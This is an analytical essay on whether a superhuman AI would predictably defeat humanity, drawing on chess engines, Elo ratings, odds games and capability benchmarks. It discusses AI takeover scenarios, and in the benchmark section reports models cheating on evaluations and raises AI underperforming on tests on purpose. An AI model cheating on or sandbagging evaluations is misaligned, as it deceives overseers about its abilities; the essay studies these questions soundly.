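# Would a contest between humanity and superhuman AI have a predictable winner?

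## Predicting who wins without predicting how

Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and the result of such a game is now hardly in doubt before it starts, though nobody can list the moves in advance. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence think the same would be true of a conflict between humanity and a superhuman AI, meaning an AI system that outperforms the best humans in the abilities that matter to the conflict. They hold that we could not foresee the AI's methods but could predict with high confidence that it would win. Critics answer that chess has features that make such a forecast possible, and that a real-world conflict may lack several of them.

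The best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They make the comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in an online answer that accompanies it, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*

### What a weaker player can know

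A program that plays chess or Go is called an engine. IBM's engine Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in a 1997 match, according to the timeline in *Chess and Informatics*. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books) that it won by brute force, evaluating 200 million possible moves a second.

A casual chess player cannot reliably predict Deep Blue's moves. If she could do so in every position, she could play those moves in her own games and would be as strong as Deep Blue. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), calls this Vinge's Principle and applies it to Deep Blue's own programmers. By building a superhuman player, they gave up the ability to foresee its moves, but they still knew that it would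 try to win and would steer the board towards positions it ranked highly.

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a smarter agent will do while being fairly sure that it will reach its goal. It is named after the science fiction author Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. Vinge himself came to a more pessimistic view, that extrapolation breaks down altogether once minds greater than ours appear.

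Being fairly sure who will win is a testable prediction, even without knowing the moves. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak spectator would guess the same next move for either man, since she can only look for the move that seems best to her. Her belief that Kasparov is the better player shows in how likely she thinks he is to win. A draw or a loss for Kasparov would count against her prediction.

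The essay's other example is a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident they will arrive. He needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads. The example shows how a known goal supports a forecast, but it doesn't cover opposition, because nobody is trying to keep the car from the airport.

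### Why the two beliefs do not clash

The moves of a chess game determine its result, so how can someone be sure of the result without being sure of any of the moves?

Arbital describes an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, the casual player writes down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 and she has no idea which it will play, she can write 5% for each. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to her probabilities. She therefore makes the same forecast for each move whether she is playing RandomBlue or Deep Blue, but her forecast of the final result should be completely different.

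A simplified case shows where the difference comes from. In this case, on each of 40 turns she narrows the choice to two moves and cannot tell which is better. Deep Blue can tell, and plays the better one. RandomBlue tosses a coin, so it plays the worse move about 20 times, and the chance that it matches Deep Blue's choice every time is roughly one in a trillion. In both games, she gives each of the two moves a 50% chance. Against Deep Blue, though, she is uncertain because she doesn't know which move is better, and Deep Blue does. RandomBlue's moves are only as good as her own guesses, so being uncertain about them leaves her either uncertain about the result or confident that RandomBlue will lose.

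Someone who could trace every consequence of the rules of chess would never have to predict the winner without predicting the moves, because she could work out the result from the board. Real players can't do this. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a vast structure of possible games that the rules completely determine. No one knows all of it, not even Stockfish, a leading engine today, but a stronger player knows more truths about it.

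This is also why a surprising move from a stronger player is bad news. Suppose the casual player expected move x, but Deep Blue plays z, which she had thought unlikely because it looked poor. Deep Blue picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, so it must have rated z above every other move. The move is probably much better than she thought, and she should lower her hopes for the game. If RandomBlue plays z on the same board, it has randomly picked a move she rightly thought was bad, and she should raise her hopes. Yudkowsky drew the same distinction in 2008 between the creative unpredictability of intelligence and the noise of a random number generator. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) opens with his remark and presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. If that result concerns exact actions, it does not rule out predicting outcomes.

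We can predict that an opponent will win without predicting its moves only if we already have good reason to think that it is stronger and is trying to win. A bizarre chess move by a stranger in a park could be brilliant or terrible. With Deep Blue, we have that reason because of its record of games, but no such record exists for a conflict between humanity and a superhuman AI.

Some games don't allow for surprises. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no program can be superhuman at it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem "rich" only if more thinking keeps yielding better solutions, and predicts surprises only in rich problems.

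### The argument from chess to superhuman AI

Yudkowsky and Soares give the argument in a few sentences of prose. Broken into premises, with a step added at 4 that the prose leaves unstated, it goes like this:

1. Stockfish 17 is better than any human at steering a chessboard.
2. Nobody can therefore predict its moves, since that would take a player at least as good as Stockfish.
3. Anybody can predict that it will beat a human, because its moves all serve an end that we know.
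4. The forecast in 3 rests on superior skill at steering, and on nothing peculiar to chess.
5. A superhuman AI would be better than humanity at predicting and steering the real world.
6. So if it were steering towards something incompatible with our survival or control, we could not predict its methods, but we could predict that it would get there.

Most people would accept premises 1 to 3. Premise 5 is close to a definition of the AI under discussion, though one can doubt whether anyone will build it. The "if" in premise 6 needs a separate argument about what AI systems will want, which the chess comparison can't provide. Lawfare's review lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The chess comparison bears on the second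 question, and the argument there depends almost entirely on premise 4.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports its confidence by distinguishing "hard calls" from "easy calls". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that hard calls concern the details of how events unfold, while easy calls concern their overall direction. In his review of the book, Adler describes easy calls as claims about where a system ends up whatever path it takes, and gives the examples of an ice cube melting in a cup of water and Stockfish winning at chess.

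I think these two examples work quite differently.

Ice melts without anything steering its molecules, because almost any way they move ends in meltwater. Random chess moves almost always lose to a competent opponent, so Stockfish wins only because it selects its moves. The argument that a superhuman AI would predictably win relies on the same kind of selection, so it depends on how far skilful choices can determine what happens in the world at large.

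According to AI Frontiers, the book also applies the claim to an AI no smarter than a "moderately genius human" that can copy itself, think faster than people and work around the clock. The chess comparison is weaker support for this case, because Stockfish wins by playing better on one board, not through greater numbers.

### Putting a number on the gap

How far one side's ability exceeds the other's is the capability gap. Chess players measure it with Elo ratings, numbers fitted to past results so that the difference between two players' numbers gives the expected score between them. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For player A against player B, with ratings Ra and Rb, the expected score is

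E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and E is ½. If A is 800 points ahead, the exponent is −800/400 = −2, so E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%. Each 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten, so the ratio is 10 to 1 at a gap of 400, 100 to 1 at 800, and 1,000 to 1 at 1,200. Because a draw counts as half a win, an expected score of 99% can mean a 98% chance of winning and a 2% chance of a draw.

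*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the engine's rating at 3700 and the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. The 818-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of about 99.1%. The blogger titotal, an ordinary player, estimated his own chance against Stockfish at 1 in 1.3 million in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 points. He thought his real chance was probably even lower, about the same as his chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

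Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6 against Kasparov, or 58%, which corresponds to a gap of only about 58 points under the same formula. Six games are far too few to estimate a rating precisely, but on that evidence a forecaster could have predicted the winner of the next game little better than a coin toss. The forecaster could have confidently picked Deep Blue against the casual player, but not against Kasparov. A confident forecast therefore requires a machine to be much better than the best human, not just slightly better.

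Elo ratings predict who will win without describing how a player thinks. In the short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a vain club player insists that no single number could sum up his style, and puts his chances against a visiting master rated 2400 at 40%. By the Elo formula, he would need a rating of about 2330, which he does not have. Another character explains that the number works because results are mostly transitive, meaning that if one player usually beats a second, who usually beats a third, the first will usually beat the third. If instead A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, the results are non-transitive and a single number is misleading. It is harder to say whether any such number could describe humanity and a superhuman AI, because they have no past games to fit it to.

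### Five conditions for a predictable winner

Chess is also zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Both players see the whole board, whereas in poker each side knows things the other does not. A program can also learn chess by self-play, which means training on games against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned this way in 2017, without studying human games, and was beating Stockfish after less than 24 hours of training spread over many processors, according to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* Self-play requires rules that a computer can run repeatedly and a result that it can score each time.

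Five conditions do most of the work when somebody forecasts the winner of a chess game and not the moves:

1. There is a measurable skill gap. Past results turn "stronger" into a probability, and so distinguish a 99% forecast from a 58% one.
2. The stronger side has many winning routes. If the opponent blocks one, others remain, and the forecaster does not need to know which of them the winner will take.
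3. Variance is low over many moves. Chess has no dice, and a long game gives the weaker side dozens of chances to go wrong, so that small advantages accumulate and a single lucky stroke seldom decides the result.
4. The objective is clear. The forecaster knows what the stronger side is steering towards, and everyone can agree afterwards on whether it got there.
5. The rules are fixed. They limit what either side can do, so the skill that won the earlier games is the skill that will count in the next one.

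Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book, argues that chess is a poor model for the real world. The rules of chess are simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead, but generals and experimenters are regularly surprised, however clever they are. Chess players also start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Chess players can test how well skill makes up for a smaller force by playing at odds, where the stronger side starts without some of its pieces.

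A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* argued that when outcomes are very uncertain, an advantage in intelligence shows only on average over a very long time, and that a struggle for world domination might not last that long. As an example, the commenter said that even a meteorologist much cleverer than the commenter would struggle to beat the commenter's forecast of the weather a year ahead in a single try.

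The two camps draw opposite conclusions from the absence of fixed rules. Yudkowsky (2015) observed in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice facing a far stronger chess program still knows it won't reach out and upset the board. In a real conflict, either side might do the equivalent. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory counts this in humanity's favour, since people, unlike chess players, can and will use every tool they have. Arbital counts it in the AI's favour. It argues that where we don't know all the rules, we might not recognise a winning strategy even if someone described it to us beforehand, just as an 11th-century reader could not have understood the blueprint for a modern air conditioner. It also suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might defeat the world's combined armed forces given a protein synthesizer and a 72-hour head start. This scenario isn't a finding, but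 it illustrates the defenders' position that with a wide enough capability gap, the AI would win even without the conditions that make chess predictable.

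## Can the gap between humanity and a superhuman AI be measured?

The Elo formula turns any two numbers into a chance of winning, but whether that chance is meaningful depends on the games, if any, behind the numbers.

### What a rating rests on

Estimating a rating accurately takes many games. Deep Blue's six games against Kasparov are roughly compatible with a machine anywhere from 140 rating points weaker than he was to 300 points stronger.

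The games also have to link the players to one another. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating in a chess club would leave forecasts within the club unchanged. Forecasts for games against outsiders would be badly wrong, and only such games could expose the error. This is already a slight problem for the 818-point gap between Stockfish and Magnus Carlsen. Engines are rated mostly on games against other engines, grandmasters on games against people, and few serious games now link the two groups.

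A rating applies to one game under one set of conditions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2025 story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* noted that different people are the best in the world at classical chess, blitz (where each side has only a few minutes) and Chess960 (which shuffles the starting position).

The formula also assumes a strong form of transitivity, in which the gaps add up. If A has a 10-to-1 advantage over B, and B has the same advantage over C, the formula gives A a 100-to-1 advantage over C, even if A and C have never met.

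Extreme ratings depend heavily on the assumption that the rating formula holds across large gaps. For example, titotal, whose rating is about 1100, applied the formula across a gap of about 2,450 points to estimate that he had a 1 in 1.3 million chance of beating Stockfish. He could not realistically check this by playing, since at one game a day he would need about 3,600 years to expect a single win.

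Direct evidence would support a much weaker claim. If he lost 100 games in a row, a statistician who ignored draws could say with 95% confidence that his chance of winning each game was below about 3%, which corresponds to a gap of at least 600 points. The other 1,850 points depend on trusting the chain of players between him and the engine.

A conflict between humanity and a superhuman AI would offer none of these supports. It would happen once, perhaps after a few clashes involving weaker systems. No third party has fought both sides, so no chain of results connects them. The game would also change as people patched whatever hole the last system used and developers trained new systems. Without results, nobody can check whether gaps add up. Researchers can run repeated trials on parts of such a conflict, such as breaking into computers, and could rate AI systems and people on each part.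 Somebody would still have to decide how much each rating counts.

### Which humans, and which AI?

A rating compares two players, but it isn't obvious who the players are in this contest. An AI could be far better than any single person at the abilities that matter, yet its opponent could be a state, an industry or the whole of civilisation. Arbital defines a superintelligence as strictly better than "any and all humans" on every cognitive problem, and that phrase could mean each human individually or all humans working together.

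In chess, it hardly matters whether the gap is measured against the best individual or against humanity as a whole. The club player in Yudkowsky's story loses to a visiting master, Mr. Assi, then proposes that they play as a team so that each can cover the other's weaknesses, but Assi declines. Tessa, a young woman who later argues with the club player, explains that describing a position to him and checking his answer would take Assi longer than solving it himself. But much of what humanity can do comes from dividing up work that no single person could manage, so a gap measured against the best individual may overstate the gap that would decide a conflict.

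The AI side is just as unclear. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superhuman ability. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a human and much better.

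Speed and numbers are measurable. A mind running 1,000 times faster than ours does almost three years of thinking in a day, and anyone can count copies. Quality has no comparable unit and is harder to see. The club player readily admits that Assi plays faster and can manage three games at once, but he can't imagine how Assi's moves could be better without breaking the rules.

Commenters on the story discussed whether one form could be converted into another. One thought that an average person with pen, paper and perhaps billions of years could match any intellectual feat, which would make quality a matter of speed. A reply objected that someone working through a large language model's calculations by hand would get the model's answers without understanding them. Another commenter suspected that most plans need only a certain level of intelligence. On that view, an AI with an IQ of around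 140 that acted 100,000 times faster than a person could take over the world, although some people would still beat it on parts of an IQ test.

The advantage of thinking faster depends on what else has to happen. The club player says that a faster thinker must still wait for the same number of experiments. Tessa answers that people often took a decade to have the next idea after it became possible, and that the program AlphaFold now predicts in moments protein shapes that used to take painstaking laboratory work to determine. Both are partly right, and I'd guess the balance varies by field, so even the speed-up, which is a well-defined number, doesn't give a fixed advantage in a conflict.

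### General measures of intelligence

Some theorists have tried to define ability without reference to any particular game. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known definition, universal intelligence, in 2007. They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and that gives a limited amount of reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simple environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 11 bits has half that.

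Nobody can compute this score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program, and the program's length also depends on the programming language. For forecasting a conflict, the averaging is a bigger problem. An agent could raise its score by doing better in many simple environments without improving in the one complicated environment where the conflict takes place. The definition also ignores how much time and hardware the agent uses, so it leaves out most of what speed and copying contribute. There is also no way to convert a lead of 0.05 in Υ into a chance of winning.

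Yudkowsky's notion of efficiency doesn't require a score. According to Arbital, an efficient agent never makes a mistake you can predict. You can't tell in which direction its estimates are off, and you can't think of a better way to get what it wants than the one it chose. The price of a heavily traded share is a rough example. It may well be wrong, but a newspaper reader can't reliably tell whether it is too high or too low.

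Efficiency is relative to an observer. Stockfish is efficient at chess relative to a casual player, but perhaps not relative to a grandmaster who has hours to study the position. This makes efficiency better suited than Υ to comparing an AI with humanity, but it only sets a threshold and doesn't measure how far beyond it an AI is. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* gives an intuition for how an efficient agent chooses, but warns that the metaphor is a poor guide to "the magnitude of its capabilities", since an efficient agent in a hopeless position still loses even though it finds the best move available.

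A commenter on Arbital worried instead that much of the difficulty in AI safety arises at intermediate levels of power, where systems are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. Those systems aren't efficient across the board.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no interval scale exists for AI capability. On an interval scale, one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. We would need such a scale to call one model a big leap over another. Elo points do have a constant meaning, since 400 more always multiply the odds of winning by ten, but they only measure wins at one game.

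### Current yardsticks at the top of their range

The most widely used scale that includes humans is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a task and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same task, usually six times. A curve fitted to the results gives the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time, which is its 50% time horizon.

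The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, one of its main authors admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6.

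Much of the reason is that long tasks are scarce. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimates for two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the new set take a person eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for uncertain task lengths might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any cut between 0 and 60%. Since May it has marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

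Cheating makes measurement even harder. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol puts the horizon at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how one scores the runs in which the model cheated. The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest. In the title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

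Even a precise time horizon would be a poor guide to a conflict. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes the original paper's list of ways its tasks differ from real work. None of the tasks involves cooperating or competing with another agent, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will replace workers or threaten us. That seems too harsh about the trend, since errors of a factor of two can't explain why horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude. His criticism is stronger for contests, because the tasks don't include an opponent who interferes.

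A confident forecast also depends on rare failures, which a 50% horizon doesn't capture. METR calculates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. METR also warns against speculating about horizons of months or years, because most human projects of that length involve collaboration and every task in its set is self-contained. It isn't clear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee who has a manager, or do the whole job with no manager.

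Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index of models. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics but trails Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167, so which of the two is stronger depends on the task. The index compares models with one another, so a score of 166 doesn't show how far a model is from a human expert, let alone from humanity.

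Figures from November 2026 measure the speed of AI progress more than the size of the gap. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the result. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The models behind the acceleration include several that Anthropic has not released, so ratings of public models alone are out of date. If Lewis is right about scales, the 1.9 figure also depends on how the index spaces its points.

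Many tests can no longer measure much further progress because AI scores are at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzle environments of ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* compares Astra directly with people on ARC-AGI-3, reporting that it took 51.7% fewer actions per level than human solvers on average. The article also reports that Astra's score fell to 62.7% when the organisers used their neutral test software instead of a version built around OpenAI's tools, and that the organisers don't think closed puzzles capture the complexity of the real world.

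Testers hit the same ceiling when they stop Astra from writing out its reasoning before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* can only place the model's 50% time horizon under that restriction between 8 minutes and an hour, because it solves nearly every problem in the set.

Finally, a rating reflects a player's strength only if the player is trying to win. A chess player who loses on purpose ends up with a rating below her strength, and an AI that recognises a test could likewise underperform on purpose. According to OpenAI's safety overview, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. This gives testers less reason to treat a low score as a limit on what the system can do, though it isn't evidence that the system held back.

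### The dispute over a single scale

If models' abilities are so uneven, perhaps "stronger" has no general meaning. Mr. Humman, the club player in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, takes this view of chess. He says some players are better with one tactic and some with another, so nobody in the "top tier" (where he places himself) is better than anyone else there.

Tessa asks him to imagine an arrow for every chess position, showing which of two players would probably make the better move and by how much. About 90% of the arrows point towards the stronger player, and over the positions that actually come up they combine into the difference that Elo ratings record. When he says that intelligence is not a single line either, she replies that his argument would also show that a person can't be smarter than a squirrel.

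One commenter accepted that Elo ratings work but called the arrow explanation "bogus" because it assumes that one move is better than another whoever the opponent is. A move might be good against cautious players and bad against aggressive ones. Strategies could then beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, leaving no overall order for the arrows to follow. The commenter's own explanation starts from a theorem that finite zero-sum games have a strategy no opponent can exploit, even if other strategies form cycles.

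Another commenter partly defended Tessa. In chess, one can in principle work backwards from the final positions and label every position a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play. A move that turns a win into a draw is then worse whoever the opponent is.

But perfect play in this sense doesn't guarantee strength. A third commenter imagined two programs that never worsen their position's label. One picks the moves most likely to trip up a human and beats people every time. The other offers a draw whenever the position is a theoretical draw and otherwise avoids giving its opponent chances to go wrong. If chess is a draw with perfect play, the second program might never get past a rating of 1000. Winning depends on which errors the opponent makes, so measuring one side's quality isn't enough to predict the winner.

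For real players, the commenter who raised the cycles cites *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, a 2020 paper by Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind. It pictures a game as a spinning top, with skill increasing up the axis. Players at the same height can beat one another in cycles, and the range of styles narrows as play approaches perfection. A reply added that style decides little between two players picked at random, because the difference in skill outweighs it, but that it matters among players whom selection has already made nearly equal.

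This supports Tessa's claim about Mr. Humman and the master. It would also support a forecast about a much stronger AI if the conflict were structured like these games, but nobody knows whether it would be. Even in Go, programs that beat champions have lost to a simple trick, as a later section describes. Tessa allows that other masters might find Assi's weaknesses but answers that this doesn't mean Mr. Humman could. That claim is about how well the weaker side can search for flaws, which a rating doesn't measure.

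### Knowing that a gap is large without measuring it

We can be confident that humans would win a contest against squirrels, even though nobody has rated squirrels. So a lack of measurement doesn't prove that the gap between humanity and a superhuman AI is small or unknowable. It is harder to say where our confidence about squirrels comes from, and whether we would have the same grounds for confidence about a superhuman AI.

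We can judge the case of the squirrel from long experience. In another of Tessa's examples, modern Russia discovers a portal to a parallel Earth where only early hunter-gatherers live in Eurasia. She says that Russia could get richer faster by driving them off the land than by trading with them, and few readers would need a rating to predict who would win. But the forecaster knows what Russia would bring, such as rifles and trucks. To predict an AI's victory, we would have to be confident of the result without knowing the means, and this example doesn't show that we can be.

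Tests can instead set a lower bound on ability. A student who answers every exam question correctly is at least as good as the exam demands, and may be far better. Astra's results on tests that have become too easy for it are also lower bounds. If an AI beat the best human institutions at every relevant skill anyone could test, by margins too wide for the tests to measure, a forecaster could call the gap large without putting a number on it. The forecaster would not have to decide how much each skill counts, since every weighting would favour the AI.

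Today's systems don't dominate in that way, though their weak areas keep improving. METR reported in January 2026 that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. By September, OpenAI claimed that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

Defenders of the chess comparison can reply that they mean a future system that is superhuman by definition, with a gap as wide as they like. They would still need evidence that a particular system has crossed that gap, and that a wide gap makes a win likely. An 800-point lead means 99% in chess because an enormous number of games established how rating points relate to wins. Nobody has established that relationship for a conflict between humanity and an AI, so knowing only that the gap is large would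 be a reason to favour the AI, but not to put its chances at 99% rather than 80%.

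## Chess engines that start with fewer pieces

The 818-point rating gap between Stockfish and Magnus Carlsen gives a 99% forecast only if both players start with the same pieces. Timothy B. Lee objects in Understanding AI that humanity and a superhuman AI would not start with equal resources, and that intelligence alone doesn't make up for a lack of them. He uses the Second World War as an example. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped to build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped to break German codes, but none of them ended the war with much political power. Their ideas mattered only once a government had enriched the uranium and intercepted the messages, so Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge of people cleverer than themselves.

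Games at odds put that claim to the test.

### An amateur with an extra queen

For *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, titotal played Stockfish 14 on the chess site Lichess at its strongest setting, with some of its pieces removed. When Stockfish had no queen, he won about nine games out of ten and lost the other by blundering his own queen. When it had no bishops, he won two games and lost two. When it was missing one rook, he lost about 20 games in a row before he drew one, and needed roughly 30 more to win one, a win rate of about 2%. When it was missing only a knight, he lost every game.

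His method was to avoid big mistakes and trade pieces whenever he could. Chess players traditionally count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. At queen odds he started with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, he has 27 against 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with. The method worked less well at rook odds, because a rook usually stays in its corner through the opening. He was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms until the extra rook could join in, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of his lead.

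The samples are tiny. Two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The queen-odds result is still clear enough, because the Elo formula put the human player's chance from a level start at 1 in 1.3 million.

The experiment was titotal's response to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point discussing the details because you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replied that, by the same reasoning, Stockfish should obviously beat him even when it starts without its queen, and it doesn't. There must always be some handicap that no amount of intelligence can overcome. In chess, for example, the rules make it impossible for a lone king to checkmate anyone.

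But his games show only where that point lay for Stockfish, and Stockfish turns out to be poor at playing with a handicap.

### Expecting a mistake

An ordinary engine chooses its moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. That is sensible in a level game. But when the engine is a queen down, every line loses against the best replies, so it picks the line that looks least bad, and nothing in this method favors setting traps.

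Suppose an engine in this position can choose between a quiet move and a trap. The quiet move gives it a 5% chance of winning whatever the opponent does. The trap gives it an 80% chance if the opponent misses the right reply and a 1% chance if the opponent finds it. A search that assumes the best reply values the trap at 1% and plays the quiet move. If the opponent would miss the reply 40% of the time, the trap's chance of winning is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 1%, or about 33%.

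Volunteers working on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by self-play, have built bots that account for their opponents' likely mistakes. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the bots and runs them on his home computers, describes the method in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The team first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker. Then members trained separate neural networks for particular handicaps, on 100,000 to 500,000 games each. In these games, Leela starts a piece or more down against a second network trained on human games to imitate people. Leela's network always plays the handicapped side, so it learns which mistakes a human on the other side is likely to make.

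*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes the third improvement, a change to the search. Leela examines possible positions one at a time and returns most often to the moves that work out well for the side playing them, so as it searches further, it settles on the opponent's best reply. Joshi's version does this for the opponent only up to a set number of visits, then keeps choosing among the replies in the same proportions. If six of the first ten visits went to a natural-looking reply and four to the correct one, the search keeps giving the natural reply a 60% chance, even after finding that it loses.

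Joshi tested both versions at queen odds against a fixed opponent. The ordinary search won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions per move, 35% at 800, and only 25% at 20,000. It did worse at 20,000 than at 800 because it found the replies that defeat its own traps and stopped setting them. The new version won 37%, 58% and 82% at the same settings. A stronger search with wrong assumptions about its opponent can therefore do worse than a weaker one, and titotal won partly because Stockfish made wrong assumptions about how he would play.

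Even a simple correction would probably have changed titotal's result. In early 2024, before anyone had trained a network for queen odds, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the team's queen-odds bot at about 1800 on Lichess's scale for games of moderate length. titotal was at 1600 on the same scale, so by the Elo formula he would have scored about 24% against it.

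### Grandmasters at a handicap

Since then, Leela has played much stronger people. In these scores, Leela's points come first and a draw counts as half a point. The times are what the human had for the whole game, plus the seconds added after each move.

| Opponent | Leela started without | Human's time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | a knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3–7 |
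| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | a knight | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | a knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | a knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | a rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| Top-50 grandmasters, 2025 | a rook | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5–14.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | a rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
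| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | a queen, with Xiong missing a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The team used a general network with contempt against Navara and a network trained for the handicap against Liang. The difference between the two scores corresponds to about 280 rating points, although 10 and 14 games are too few for a precise estimate.

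The Jerusalem event is the best test of slow play at rook odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the players competed for prize money and had 90 minutes each, while Leela moved quickly in up to 12 games at once on a single home graphics card. Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The humans' average rating was 2166, so Leela performed like a player rated about 2321 with a full set of pieces. Twelve of the 17 players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings.

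The organisers also checked the games with Stockfish, which scores each player's accuracy by how close their moves came to its own choices. Nobody who scored below 97% won a game. Some players lost with 90–92%, a respectable score in an ordinary game. The 97% figure partly follows from the set-up, because a player who starts a rook ahead is already winning and only has to avoid giving the lead back, which is roughly what accuracy measures. Still, a few errors were enough to lose. Leela rarely won because its opponent made an obvious blunder. It kept the position complicated until the opponent made one serious mistake that made the game close, and then small mistakes decided it.

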